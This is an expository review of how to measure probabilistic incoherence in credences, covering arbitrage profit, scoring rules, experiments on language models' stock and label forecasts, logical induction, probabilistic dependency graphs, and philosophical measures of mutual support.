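The argument for the first two distances in the list comes from scoring rules. James Joyce showed that for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences are certain to score better. Hess and Levine cite a 2009 theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that shows how to find them. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best by stating their real credences, and every proper scoring rule has a matching distance. Moving to the coherent credences that are closest by this distance improves the score by at least that distance. Squared distance matches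 the Brier score, and binary relative entropy matches the logarithmic score, which is a penalty of −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome.

For the second pair in the table, the closest coherent credences by binary relative entropy are 0.951 and 0.049. If the statement is true, the penalty falls from 0.246 to 0.101. If it is false, the penalty falls from 6.166 to 6.021. The improvement is 0.145 in both cases, as in the table. Correcting the incoherence guarantees a lower penalty, but the penalty can still be very high, as 6.021 is here.

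The reversed version has a different justification, which applies when each credence is the share of successes in a separate series of independent trials. Hess and Levine prove that minimizing this distance, with each event weighted by its number of trials, gives the coherent probabilities that make the observed shares most likely. This makes the reversed version a natural choice when an examiner takes credences from shares of repeated samples.

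The choice matters when the examiner wants to correct the credences as well as score them. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the stated credences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. Correcting them with binary relative entropy gives 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89. The reversed version gives 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66, which makes the second event almost three times as probable.

Summed distances also grow when questions are repeated. If an examiner asks for the two credences of 0.60 twice and gets the same answers, all three summed distances double, while the arbitrage profit stays at 0.1. Hess and Levine raise a similar problem for combining the opinions of several experts. A meteorologist who gives clouds a 70% chance has already implied a 30% chance of a clear sky, and should not gain influence by saying so separately.

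### Fifteen models forecast the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 language models on forecasts of stock returns in 100 cases, using two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a smaller rise, or a rise of more than one standard deviation. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

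OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.1994. On average, making its 14 credences coherent required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

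The models differed much less in accuracy than in profit. Their profits spanned a factor of about 100, but their mean Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. A forecaster who knew only that returns followed a bell curve would expect to score about 0.205 on these 14 events, so there was little room for a better model to stand out. Accuracy might vary much more on more predictable events. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the period began, so it could not have seen the actual returns in training, but some of the other models may have, which could affect their accuracy scores.

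Questions that connected several events produced more incoherence. When the researchers added 16 questions about two stocks together, GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions cannot lower the profit, so the researchers also compared question sets of equal size. In the more closely linked sets, the joint questions covered every way one event could happen, so coherence required their credences to add up to the credence in that event. The profit was 0.0010 higher in these sets for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days.

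Small changes to the prompt also had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B:

- **Useful information.** Telling the model how often past returns fell in each range lowered the profit. Instructions to count these frequencies itself and then adjust them raised it sharply. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.
- **Irrelevant information.** The researchers added one of seven personal notes to the question. Most of the notes raised the profit significantly, some of them about tenfold. The largest increases came from a user's uninformed guess of 70% and from an expression of optimism. Even a remark that the user had drunk coffee, or that a phone battery was at 70%, had an effect.
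- **Repetition.** Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.
- **Related questions.** Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the profit. Asking about all 14 events together lowered it almost to the level that rounding could explain.

The 70% guess plausibly has this effect because it pulls every answer towards 70%, including the credences in both an event and its complement, so their sum rises above 1.

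The result for all 14 questions together suggests that the model can apply the rules of probability when the prompt shows which events are related. A user who asks a single question does not get this benefit. An examiner can therefore make the same model look coherent or incoherent by choosing how to group the questions.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, so the measure detected incoherence years before anyone could check the forecasts. However, all of these results concern stock returns, and the researchers tested the prompt changes on only one model.

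### Ten questions and a correction for repeat noise

Jev, a model from TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 160 items. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from medical research supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer.

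Each item has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label, the researchers asked the model whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A tenth question asked the model to choose among the three. Probability theory dictates how the ten answers should relate. For example, if the credence in "contradiction" is 0.2, the credences in "not contradiction" and in "one of the other two labels" must both be 0.8.

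The table shows how far the credences in a label and its negation were from summing to 1, across 480 pairs. The arbitrage profit for each pair is half this gap.

| System and readout | Mean gap | Mean of the sum minus 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, own probabilities | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated numbers | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |
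| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |

The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B erred in opposite directions on the same questions, so at least part of the incoherence must come from the readout.

Jev gives slightly different answers when it receives the same question again, and this noise alone would create gaps. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to find out how large they would be. If s and n are the first credences in a label and its negation, and s′ and n′ are the second, then

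noise floor = average of |(s + n) − (s′ + n′)| / √2.

The difference between two noisy sums typically varies √2 times as much as one sum, so dividing it by √2 estimates the gap that a coherent system with the same noise would show. If the two sums are 1.03 and 1.01, the pair contributes 0.02/1.41 = 0.014. For Jev, this noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its actual gap of 0.064. Averaging the two answers reduced the gap only to 0.063, so most of it was systematic.

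Much of the bias came from questions about single labels. Jev gave these an average credence of 0.38, so its credences for the three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1. Its multiple-choice probabilities always added up to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no answers for the same label by 0.09 on average. Li and colleagues advise against using answers from the two question formats in the same decision rule.

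Confident answers can make a system look coherent, because credences close to 0 and 1 leave little room for small errors. Jev's mean gap was 0.142 where its answers were least certain and 0.018 where they were most certain. On 253 pairs selected because Jev and the token readout of Qwen3.8-27B gave similar credences to the label, the gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for the token readout, so confidence does not explain the difference between them.

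Unlike GPT-OSS-120B, Jev did not become more coherent when it received all the questions about an item together. Its mean gap stayed at 0.064.

Wording may explain some of the gap. "Not contradiction" and "one of the other two labels" describe the same event, but Jev's credences in them differed by 0.06 on average. The study also used only one general language model, with its reasoning mode turned off. A system could pass every check without reading the items by giving one third to each label and two thirds to each complement. Jev did better than that, with its most probable label matching the reference answer for 64% of items, compared with 56% for Qwen3.8-27B.

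### Full coherence is computationally out of reach

A linear program is easy to solve if the list of possible worlds is short. Forecasts for one stock involve four worlds over one day and 256 over four days. Fifty logically independent statements produce 2⁵⁰ worlds, or about a million billion. Checking whether credences in arbitrary logical statements are coherent is called probabilistic satisfiability. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of statements grows.

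An examiner can avoid this difficulty by checking small groups of statements. Dragonevskiy considers gamblers who may bet on at most k statements at a time, linked by a known rule of inference. For a fixed k, the amount of computation grows only moderately with the number of statements. The profit found this way is a lower limit on the full arbitrage profit, so any positive value proves that the credences are incoherent. If the value is zero, each small group is coherent, but the full set may still be incoherent. For example, the credences of 0.9 about Ann, Ben and Cal pass every check of two statements but fail the check of all three.

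The problem is worse for the system itself, because coherence requires it to know every logical consequence of what it believes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit can't meet this standard, and a credence of about 10% seems sensible.

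*Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a weaker standard, also called logical induction. A reasoner expresses its credences in mathematical statements as prices, and revises them daily while a slow process proves theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no gambler who can calculate trades in a reasonable (polynomial) time can earn unlimited profits over time while risking a limited amount. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the main theorem, that for any such process of proof, a computable sequence of credences meets the standard.

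The credences of a logical inductor become coherent in the limit. That would be a weak guarantee by itself, because a reasoner could meet it while giving 100% to two incompatible results of a calculation until the calculation finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors also learn many such relationships between statements before they can prove the individual statements, but describe their algorithm as impractical. The known limits on how long the learning takes are also loose.

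Logical induction therefore gives an examiner a reason to tolerate some incoherence, but no way to measure it. Its criterion restricts profits over unlimited time, so no finite set of answers can violate it. Logical induction also does little to excuse the failures in the experiments above, because it takes almost no calculation to see that the probabilities of a label and its negation must add up to 1.

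### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are incoherent because of how they work. When asked for a probability, a model predicts which number is likely to come next in the text, which is a different task from estimating how likely the event is.

His example involves two events, A and B, that cannot both happen. The model divides its token probabilities among three coherent hypotheses about their chances.

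| Hypothesis | Token probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the model always gives its most probable answer. This is 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for "A or B", because P2 and P3 both give 30% for "A or B" and have a combined token probability of 0.6. The answers for A and B should add up to the answer for "A or B", but they add up to 70%. If each ticket pays 100 dollars, the model buys tickets on A and B for a total of 70 dollars and sells a ticket on "A or B" for 30, so it is certain to lose 40 dollars. The arbitrage profit is 0.133 per unit staked.

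A person with the same doubts would average the three hypotheses and get coherent probabilities of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

The argument depends on two assumptions, which Goldstein states. The token probabilities for different questions must fit together in meaning, as they do in the table, and the model must be uncertain enough that no hypothesis has a token probability of one half or more. He defends the second by pointing out that training rewards models for spreading their predictions over several plausible continuations. He also considers three ways of escaping the conclusion:

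- **Asking everything in one conversation.** The model can then see that it has already said 30% and 40%, and can answer 70%. Goldstein accepts this reply, but says that any coherent agent would exist only within that conversation.
- **Looking inside the model.** The internal states might be coherent even if the answers are not. Goldstein replies that such states would not be beliefs, because they do not combine with desires to produce coherent actions.
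- **Changing the token probabilities.** A model could distort its predictions about "A or B" to match its answers about A and B. Goldstein expects this to make it worse at predicting text, so training would work against it.

Andrews and Sarkar found near-zero profit when they asked all 14 questions together, which supports the first reply. The incoherence in Goldstein's example comes from reading a single number off a whole distribution, so an examiner can remedy it by averaging many stated numbers, provided the model samples its answers instead of always choosing the most probable one. The averages are 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are the coherent credences of the person who averages.

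The incoherence in the experiments seems to have another cause. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so it usually did not spread its predictions as the argument requires, and averaging hardly helped. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were also inconsistent in meaning, as the model often rejected both a label and its negation. Both models failed to connect related questions, and Goldstein's argument does not show that next-word prediction makes such failures unavoidable.

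Dragonevskiy reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In the example, two writers produce the training texts, and one always asserts A while the other always denies it. The one who asserts A wrote 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of these texts therefore gives A a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A gambler can buy a ticket on A at 0.4, sell it at 0.6, and keep 0.2 whether or not A is true. More data would not prevent this loss, because the predictor is already perfect.

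The style is evidence about the author, so one could argue that the predictor is being reasonable. Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence in the training texts, but replies that a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether A is true. The gap counts as incoherence only if the examiner has decided that the two questions mean the same thing. Andrews similarly advises assigning the model one role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role.

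Dragonevskiy measured this kind of gap in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024 within a single question format, while the mean profit was between 0.021 and 0.151 across a true-or-false question in English and a yes-or-no question in Russian. The low figures within a format are partly misleading, because Qwen2.5-7B gave almost everything a credence close to 0 or 1, and a model can satisfy many of the rules that way without knowledge. In an early run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, and the comparison between formats exposed the mistake.

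## Inconsistency of linked probability judgments, measured by relative entropy

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain, an 80% chance of flight delays if it rains, and a 20% chance of delays if it doesn't. Together these imply a 50% chance of delays. If the forecaster also says the chance of delays is 80%, the numbers conflict. Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern developed a measure of such conflicts. It represents the judgments as a graph, lets an examiner trust some more than others, and uses relative entropy to calculate how far the best-fitting probability distribution departs from them.

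### Graphs that can contradict themselves

In *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, Richardson and Halpern (2021) draw a node for each variable, such as rain or delays, and an arrow for each judgment. Each arrow has a probability distribution over its target for every value of its source, so the arrow from rain to delays includes both the 80% and the 20%. An unconditional judgment, such as the 50% chance of rain, is an arrow from a dummy node with only one possible value.

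In a Bayesian network, the standard graph for such problems, each node has a single probability table instead. Once the node for delays has a table of their probabilities given rain, the network can't hold a second set of probabilities for delays. In a dependency graph, the examiner can add the second set as another arrow and delete it later without affecting the rest of the graph.

Richardson and Halpern give a reason for keeping a contradiction on record. In their example, a traveller named Grok is 95% sure that guns are illegal in a district and thinks there is a 10% chance that "floomps" are. She then becomes 92% sure that "floomp" is another word for gun. No probability distribution fits all three judgments. But if she has mixed up two definitions of "gun", adjusting the numbers immediately would erase her original judgments, and she would do better to look up the law.

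### The score of a distribution

Each arrow has two weights. The weight β is the examiner's confidence in the arrow's probabilities, and α is the examiner's confidence that the target depends on the source in the way the arrow indicates. Richardson and Halpern mostly set α to 1.

The method scores every candidate distribution μ over the variables in two parts. The first is the incompatibility:

Incompatibility = sum over arrows of β × average of D(μ(Y|x)‖p(Y|x))

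Here p(Y|x) is the arrow's distribution for its target Y when the source has the value x, and μ(Y|x) is the candidate's. The average weights each x by its probability under μ. The second part is the information deficiency:

Information deficiency = sum over arrows of α × H(Y|X) − H(μ)

H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y for someone who knows X, and H(μ) is the entropy of the whole distribution. The deficiency therefore compares the information needed to fill in each target from its source with the information needed to describe the whole situation. The full score is

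Score = incompatibility + γ × information deficiency,

where the examiner chooses γ, which is zero or more. The inconsistency of the graph is the lowest score that any distribution achieves.

When γ = 0 and every β is 1, the inconsistency of unconditional judgments about yes-or-no events equals the summed binary relative entropy that Hess and Levine use to measure distance from the coherent set. Dependency graphs extend this measure to conditional judgments and add the weights and γ.

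### Two judgments about one event

Suppose a model gives the same event a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a question and 0.3 under another. The examiner trusts both equally (β = 1) and sets γ to 0. A candidate distribution that gives the event a probability of 0.6, halfway between the two, has a relative entropy of 0.311 nats from the first judgment and 0.192 from the second, so its score is 0.503. The best candidate gives the event a probability of 0.66 and has a score of 0.207 + 0.279 = 0.486, so the inconsistency is about 0.49 nats.

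Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives a formula for two judgments with any weights r and s. In this case it is

Inconsistency = −(r + s) ln[(0.9^r × 0.3^s)^(1/(r+s)) + (0.1^r × 0.7^s)^(1/(r+s))]

With both weights at 1, the terms in the square brackets are √0.27 = 0.520 and √0.07 = 0.265. Their sum is 0.784, and −2 ln 0.784 = 0.49. The best compromise is the first term's share of the sum, 0.520/0.784 = 0.66.

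| Weight of 0.9 | Weight of 0.3 | Best compromise | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 nats |
| 2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.97 nats |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 nats |
| 1 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.77 nats |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| infinite | 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 nats |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 1.03 nats |

The weights can determine whether the event is likely or unlikely under the compromise. Doubling both weights also doubles the inconsistency of the same two judgments.

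The last two rows are the relative entropies D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) between the judgments. Richardson explains that relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions because it measures the conflict for someone who refuses to revise the first distribution.

### Rain, delays and a loophole

With every β at 1 and γ = 0, the forecaster's judgments about rain and delays have an inconsistency of 0.105 nats, and the best compromise changes every number. The calculation reduces to the conflict between the implied 50% chance of delays and the stated 80%: −2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2)) = 0.105.

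| Judgment | Stated | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Delays if it rains | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Delays if it doesn't rain | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Delays | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Averaging over the source can hide a contradiction. Suppose two judgments agree about delays in dry weather, but one gives a 90% chance of delays if it rains and the other gives 10%. If no judgment says how likely rain is, a candidate that gives rain a probability of zero fits both, and the inconsistency is zero. Adding a judgment that the chance of rain is 50%, with a weight of 1, raises the inconsistency to 0.39 nats. Even then, the best compromise reduces the conflict partly by lowering the chance of rain to 26%. With infinite weight on the 50%, the inconsistency is 0.51 nats. To catch disagreements about what happens if it rains, an examiner therefore needs a firm judgment about how likely rain is.

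### What γ changes

A very small γ breaks ties between distributions that fit the graph equally well. If a graph specifies only that rain has a 50% chance and a strike has a 50% chance, many distributions fit it perfectly. Of these, the one in which rain and the strike are independent has the lowest information deficiency. Richardson and Halpern prove that as γ approaches zero, exactly one distribution remains, and that it still has the lowest possible incompatibility.

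A larger γ can change the result completely. In one of their examples, two sources agree that an event has a probability of 0.7. The table compares this case with the judgments of 0.9 and 0.3, with all weights set to 1.

| γ | 0.7 and 0.7: compromise | 0.7 and 0.7: inconsistency | 0.9 and 0.3: compromise | 0.9 and 0.3: inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.663 | 0.486 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.756 | 0.293 nats | 0.711 | 0.798 nats |
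| 1 | 0.845 | 0.545 nats | 0.794 | 1.079 nats |

At γ = 1, the method multiplies the odds, so two judgments of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. This makes sense for two witnesses with independent evidence, provided the event was as likely as not before they spoke, but not for one model that has answered the same question twice. The inconsistency is also positive even though the judgments agree, so the score no longer works as a test of consistency. An examiner can avoid both problems by setting γ to 0.

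### Where the weights come from

Richardson and Halpern let whoever draws the graph choose the confidence weights. Richardson sets them to 1 by default and calls this a convenient choice of units, because their relative sizes are what matter.

A system's credences do not determine the weights. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) defines confidence as the amount of trust someone places in incoming information, and distinguishes it from probability. A person can completely trust a report that a coin lands heads half the time. Likewise, a model's answer of 0.9 may deserve less weight than its answer of 0.5.

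*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) interprets β as the effective number of independent reports that support a judgment. An examiner could therefore set β by counting reports, but repeated answers from one model, such as the mostly identical ones from GPT-OSS-120B, are rarely independent. Counting five identical answers to each question as five reports would multiply the inconsistency by five without any new evidence of conflict.

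Equal weights are easier to defend, but they treat a careful estimate and a guess alike. Richardson also proves that adding judgments or raising weights never lowers the inconsistency. Scores can therefore be compared only when the questions are the same, as with the arbitrage profit, and here the weights must match too.

### Judgments of 0 and 1

If one judgment gives an event a probability of 1, the relative entropy is infinite for every candidate that gives the event a lower probability. The compromise must then be 1, even if the examiner gives that judgment a weight of only 0.01. If the other judgment is 0.3 with a weight of s, the inconsistency is s × ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20s, whatever the weight of the certain judgment.

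If one judgment is 1 and the other is 0, no candidate fits both and the inconsistency is infinite. One such pair makes the whole graph's score infinite, so an examiner can't tell from it whether the other judgments are consistent. The arbitrage profit for the same pair is only 0.5.

Judgments close to 0 and 1 cause a milder version of this problem. The inconsistency is 3.23 nats for judgments of 0.99 and 0.01, and 5.52 nats for 0.999 and 0.001. Each further nine adds about 2.3 nats. An examiner could replace every 1 with 0.99 or 0.999, but the scores of the worst contradictions would then depend on that choice. This matters for models such as Qwen2.5-7B, which gave almost everything a credence near 0 or 1 in Dragonevskiy's tests.

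### Machine-learning losses as inconsistencies

A loss is a number that a training program tries to reduce. Richardson proves that many standard losses are equal to the inconsistency of a suitable dependency graph. For example, suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.2 and it then rains. A graph that contains the model's judgment and the certainty of rain has an inconsistency of −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, which is the usual logarithmic penalty. Other losses need slightly larger graphs:

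- **Cross-entropy**, the usual loss for classifiers, comes from a predictor and a set of labelled data with infinite weight. The inconsistency equals the loss minus a constant that depends only on the data.
- **Mean squared error** comes from treating the predictions and the labels as the centres of bell curves of standard width. The inconsistency is half the average squared difference between them.
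- **Accuracy** comes from a predictor and the true labels, both stated with certainty, and a distribution of inputs with weight β. A predictor that is right 80% of the time has an inconsistency of −β ln 0.8 = 0.22β. The only way to reconcile the predictor with the labels is to give the inputs on which they disagree a probability of zero, much as the candidate above gave zero to rain.
- **Regularization**, a penalty for complicated models, comes from a prior belief about the model's parameters. The strength of the penalty is the confidence in that belief.

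Richardson concludes that engineers should state what they believe and how firmly, then derive the loss function from those beliefs. Engineers who choose cross-entropy implicitly trust their data completely.

The result does not show that a system with low inconsistency is accurate. The prediction losses depend on the truth only because the graph contains observations or labels. In a graph containing only a model's own credences, inconsistency does not depend on the truth. Samiei and colleagues point out that setting every belief to a uniform distribution would immediately remove all inconsistency.

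Any non-negative loss L equals the inconsistency of a graph in which an event with probability e^(−L) has certainly happened. Equating a loss with an inconsistency is therefore informative only when the graph is a natural description of the situation, which Richardson argues is true for the standard losses.

Samiei and colleagues show that the same inconsistency can be reduced in different ways. In a graph with an input, a predictor and a label, training reduces it by changing the predictor, and inference reduces it by changing the label. Changing the input instead produces an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the network gives it a chosen label.

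### The cost of the calculation

In *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any distribution fits all the judgments in a graph. Even approximating the inconsistency to a fixed precision is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

They also present the first practical algorithm, which is efficient when the graph resembles a tree. It works in three steps:

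1. It sorts the variables into overlapping clusters, so that every arrow lies inside a cluster and the clusters form a tree.
2. It stores a separate probability table for each cluster and requires neighbouring clusters to agree on the variables they share.
3. It finds the tables with the lowest score by convex optimization, a kind of problem in which every local minimum is a global one.

To find the tie-breaking distribution as γ approaches zero, the algorithm first minimizes the incompatibility, then minimizes the information deficiency among the distributions that reach that minimum.

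For a chain of 50 yes-or-no variables, the algorithm needs 49 tables of four entries each instead of one table with 2⁵⁰ entries. Its running time depends mainly on the treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the best possible arrangement. For yes-or-no variables, adding one to the treewidth multiplies the proven limit on the running time by 16. At a fixed treewidth, that limit grows roughly with the fourth power of the total number of variables and arrows.

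Richardson and colleagues tested the method on random graphs with up to 10 variables and 15 arrows. It was much more accurate than two general-purpose optimizers, Adam and L-BFGS, and faster on small graphs, but it used more memory. The algorithm does not cover large values of γ, for which the problem may no longer be convex.

They also prove that calculating the inconsistency is closely related to answering questions about the variables. One can find the probability of an event by adding a hypothetical judgment about it and choosing the value that gives the least inconsistency. In the example of 0.9 and 0.3, a third judgment of 0.66 leaves the inconsistency at 0.49 nats, and any other value raises it.

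When the whole graph is too large, Samiei and colleagues propose examining one part at a time. This underestimates the inconsistency because it misses conflicts between the part and the rest. They tested this approach on four artificial graphs with four to seven variables, and it reduced the inconsistency in all of them.

### Has anyone applied the measure to a language model?

No published work appears to use this measure to score a language model's beliefs. Richardson's list of publications contained none as of June 2026.

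*Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closest, because it tests whether frontier language models follow the law of total probability, the rule that the forecaster broke. In these tests, a model has to infer a hidden variable from evidence in the prompt. Its direct answer should equal the average of its answers for each value of that variable, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. The study was motivated by Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a system that predicts but does not pursue goals. Scientist AI's training would penalize these inconsistencies, but current frontier models are not trained this way.

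An examiner could enter the answers from such a test into a dependency graph and calculate their inconsistency in nats. Each arrow normally requires a probability for every value of its source, but *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency* (Richardson, 2024) includes a construction for a single conditional probability, such as the chance of delays if it rains.

Like the arbitrage profit, the result would probably depend on whether the examiner collected the answers in one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that credences collected in separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, while those of stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

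## Measures of mutual support, and whether more of it means more truth

Credences in unrelated statements can still obey every rule of probability. Philosophers often use "coherence" in a more demanding sense, to mean how strongly the statements in a set support each other. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of three witnesses to a robbery. One says that John was at the scene, another that he has a gun, and the third that he transferred a large sum to his bank account soon afterwards. None of the witnesses is very credible alone, but their stories fit together so well that most people would suspect John.

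### Shogenji's ratio and the Glass–Olsson overlap

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis called a set of statements congruent if each is more probable if the others are true. Olsson shows that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose all students and nobody else like parties, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and very few students are in their eighties. The statements that a murder suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds are then congruent, although the first two hardly fit the last two. The test also has only two results, pass and fail.

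Later measures have degrees. Tomoji Shogenji proposed one in 1999, and Glass and Olsson independently proposed another in 2002. For two statements they are

Shogenji's ratio = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

The ratio is the probability that both statements are true, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. It is 1 for independent statements, higher if they support each other and lower if they conflict. The overlap is the probability that both are true, given that at least one is. It runs from 0 for incompatible statements to 1 for equivalent ones.

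| Pair | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A or B) | Ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable statements | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Probable statements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.95 |

The measures rank the two pairs in opposite orders. In the improbable pair, learning B raises the probability of A eightfold, from 0.1 to 0.8. In the probable pair, A starts at 0.8, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. The overlap is higher for the probable pair because when one of its statements is true, the other almost always is too. The probability that exactly one statement is true is 0.04 in both pairs, but this is a third of the probability that at least one is true in the improbable pair (0.12) and about a twentieth in the probable pair (0.82).

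### The link with entropy

Shogenji's ratio considers only the case in which both statements are true. An examiner can calculate the same ratio for all four combinations of true and false, take the logarithms, and average them by probability. For the improbable pair, this gives

0.08 ln 8 + 2 × 0.02 ln(0.02/0.09) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.81) = 0.179 nats.

The result is the mutual information of A and B. Because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference, the average splits into entropies:

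Mutual information = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Here H(A, B) is the entropy over the four combinations. For the improbable pair, mutual information is 0.325 + 0.325 − 0.471 = 0.179 nats. For the probable pair, it is 1.001 − 0.659 = 0.342 nats, where 1.001 is the sum of the two single entropies. Mutual information therefore ranks the probable pair first, although it is an average of logarithms of Shogenji's ratio.

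Mutual information differs from support because it measures only how much knowing whether one statement is true reduces uncertainty about the other. If a statement and its negation each have a probability of 0.5, Shogenji's ratio is 0, since they can't both be true. But their mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two statements, because knowing whether either one is true settles the other.

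### How prior probabilities affect the scores

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. In one case, two witnesses both say that Steve did it. In another, both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. The overlap is 1 in both cases, but Shogenji's ratio is 10 in the first and 3.33 in the second, because for equivalent statements it equals 1 divided by their probability. Olsson sees some merit in both results, because the witnesses agree completely in each case but agreement on a single name is more striking.

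For independent statements, the ratio is always 1, while the overlap depends on how probable they are. The overlap of two such statements is 0.05 if each has a probability of 0.1, and 0.82 if each has a probability of 0.9. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) gives an example in which this makes the overlap misleading, where two witnesses report that Mr A and Ms B both went to a party.

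| | P(A) | P(B) if A goes | P(B) if A stays away | Ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms B avoids Mr A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Ms B likes Mr A's company | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 0.26 |

The reports fit together better when she likes his company than when she avoids him. But the overlap is higher when she avoids him, because in that case both were likely to come anyway. Adding a statement also can't raise the overlap, even when it makes the other statements fit together better. For example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit together poorly until one learns that Tweety is a penguin.

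Shogenji's ratio can miss support between pairs of statements in a larger set. Three statements can support each other in pairs while the probability that all three are true is the same as if they were independent. The ratio for the set is then 1, which is also its value when there is no support.

Hartmann and Trpin combine the two ideas by dividing the overlap by the value it would have if the statements were independent. The party reports then score 0.93 when Ms B avoids Mr A and 4.25 when she likes his company. The measure also counts as coherent the three statements that support each other only in pairs. The improbable pair above scores 12.7 and the probable pair 1.43, so the combined measure ranks the improbable pair higher, as Shogenji's ratio does.

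### Independent and partly reliable witnesses

A well-made novel can be more coherent than real life, so mutual support alone is no evidence of truth. Philosophers therefore ask whether a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true, other things being equal, when people have actually reported those statements. Olsson argues that the answer is yes only if two conditions hold.

- **Partial reliability.** Each report must raise the probability of its content without making it certain. Olsson proves that if two independent reports are each worthless alone, they remain worthless together, however well their contents fit. Fully reliable reports are true whether they cohere or not.
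- **Independence.** Each report must depend only on the fact it is about. Once one knows whether John has a gun, no other fact and no other witness's report should change the probability that this witness says he has one. Witnesses who settled on a story beforehand fail this condition.

Independent reports can still make each other more likely. If one witness says John is a professional criminal, it becomes more likely that another will say he has a gun, because criminals more often have guns.

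Repeated samples from one language model do not meet the independence condition, which requires them to be independent given the fact. They are independent given the model and the question, because each sample uses fresh random numbers. But the same training shapes every sample, so a model can repeat one wrong answer ten times.

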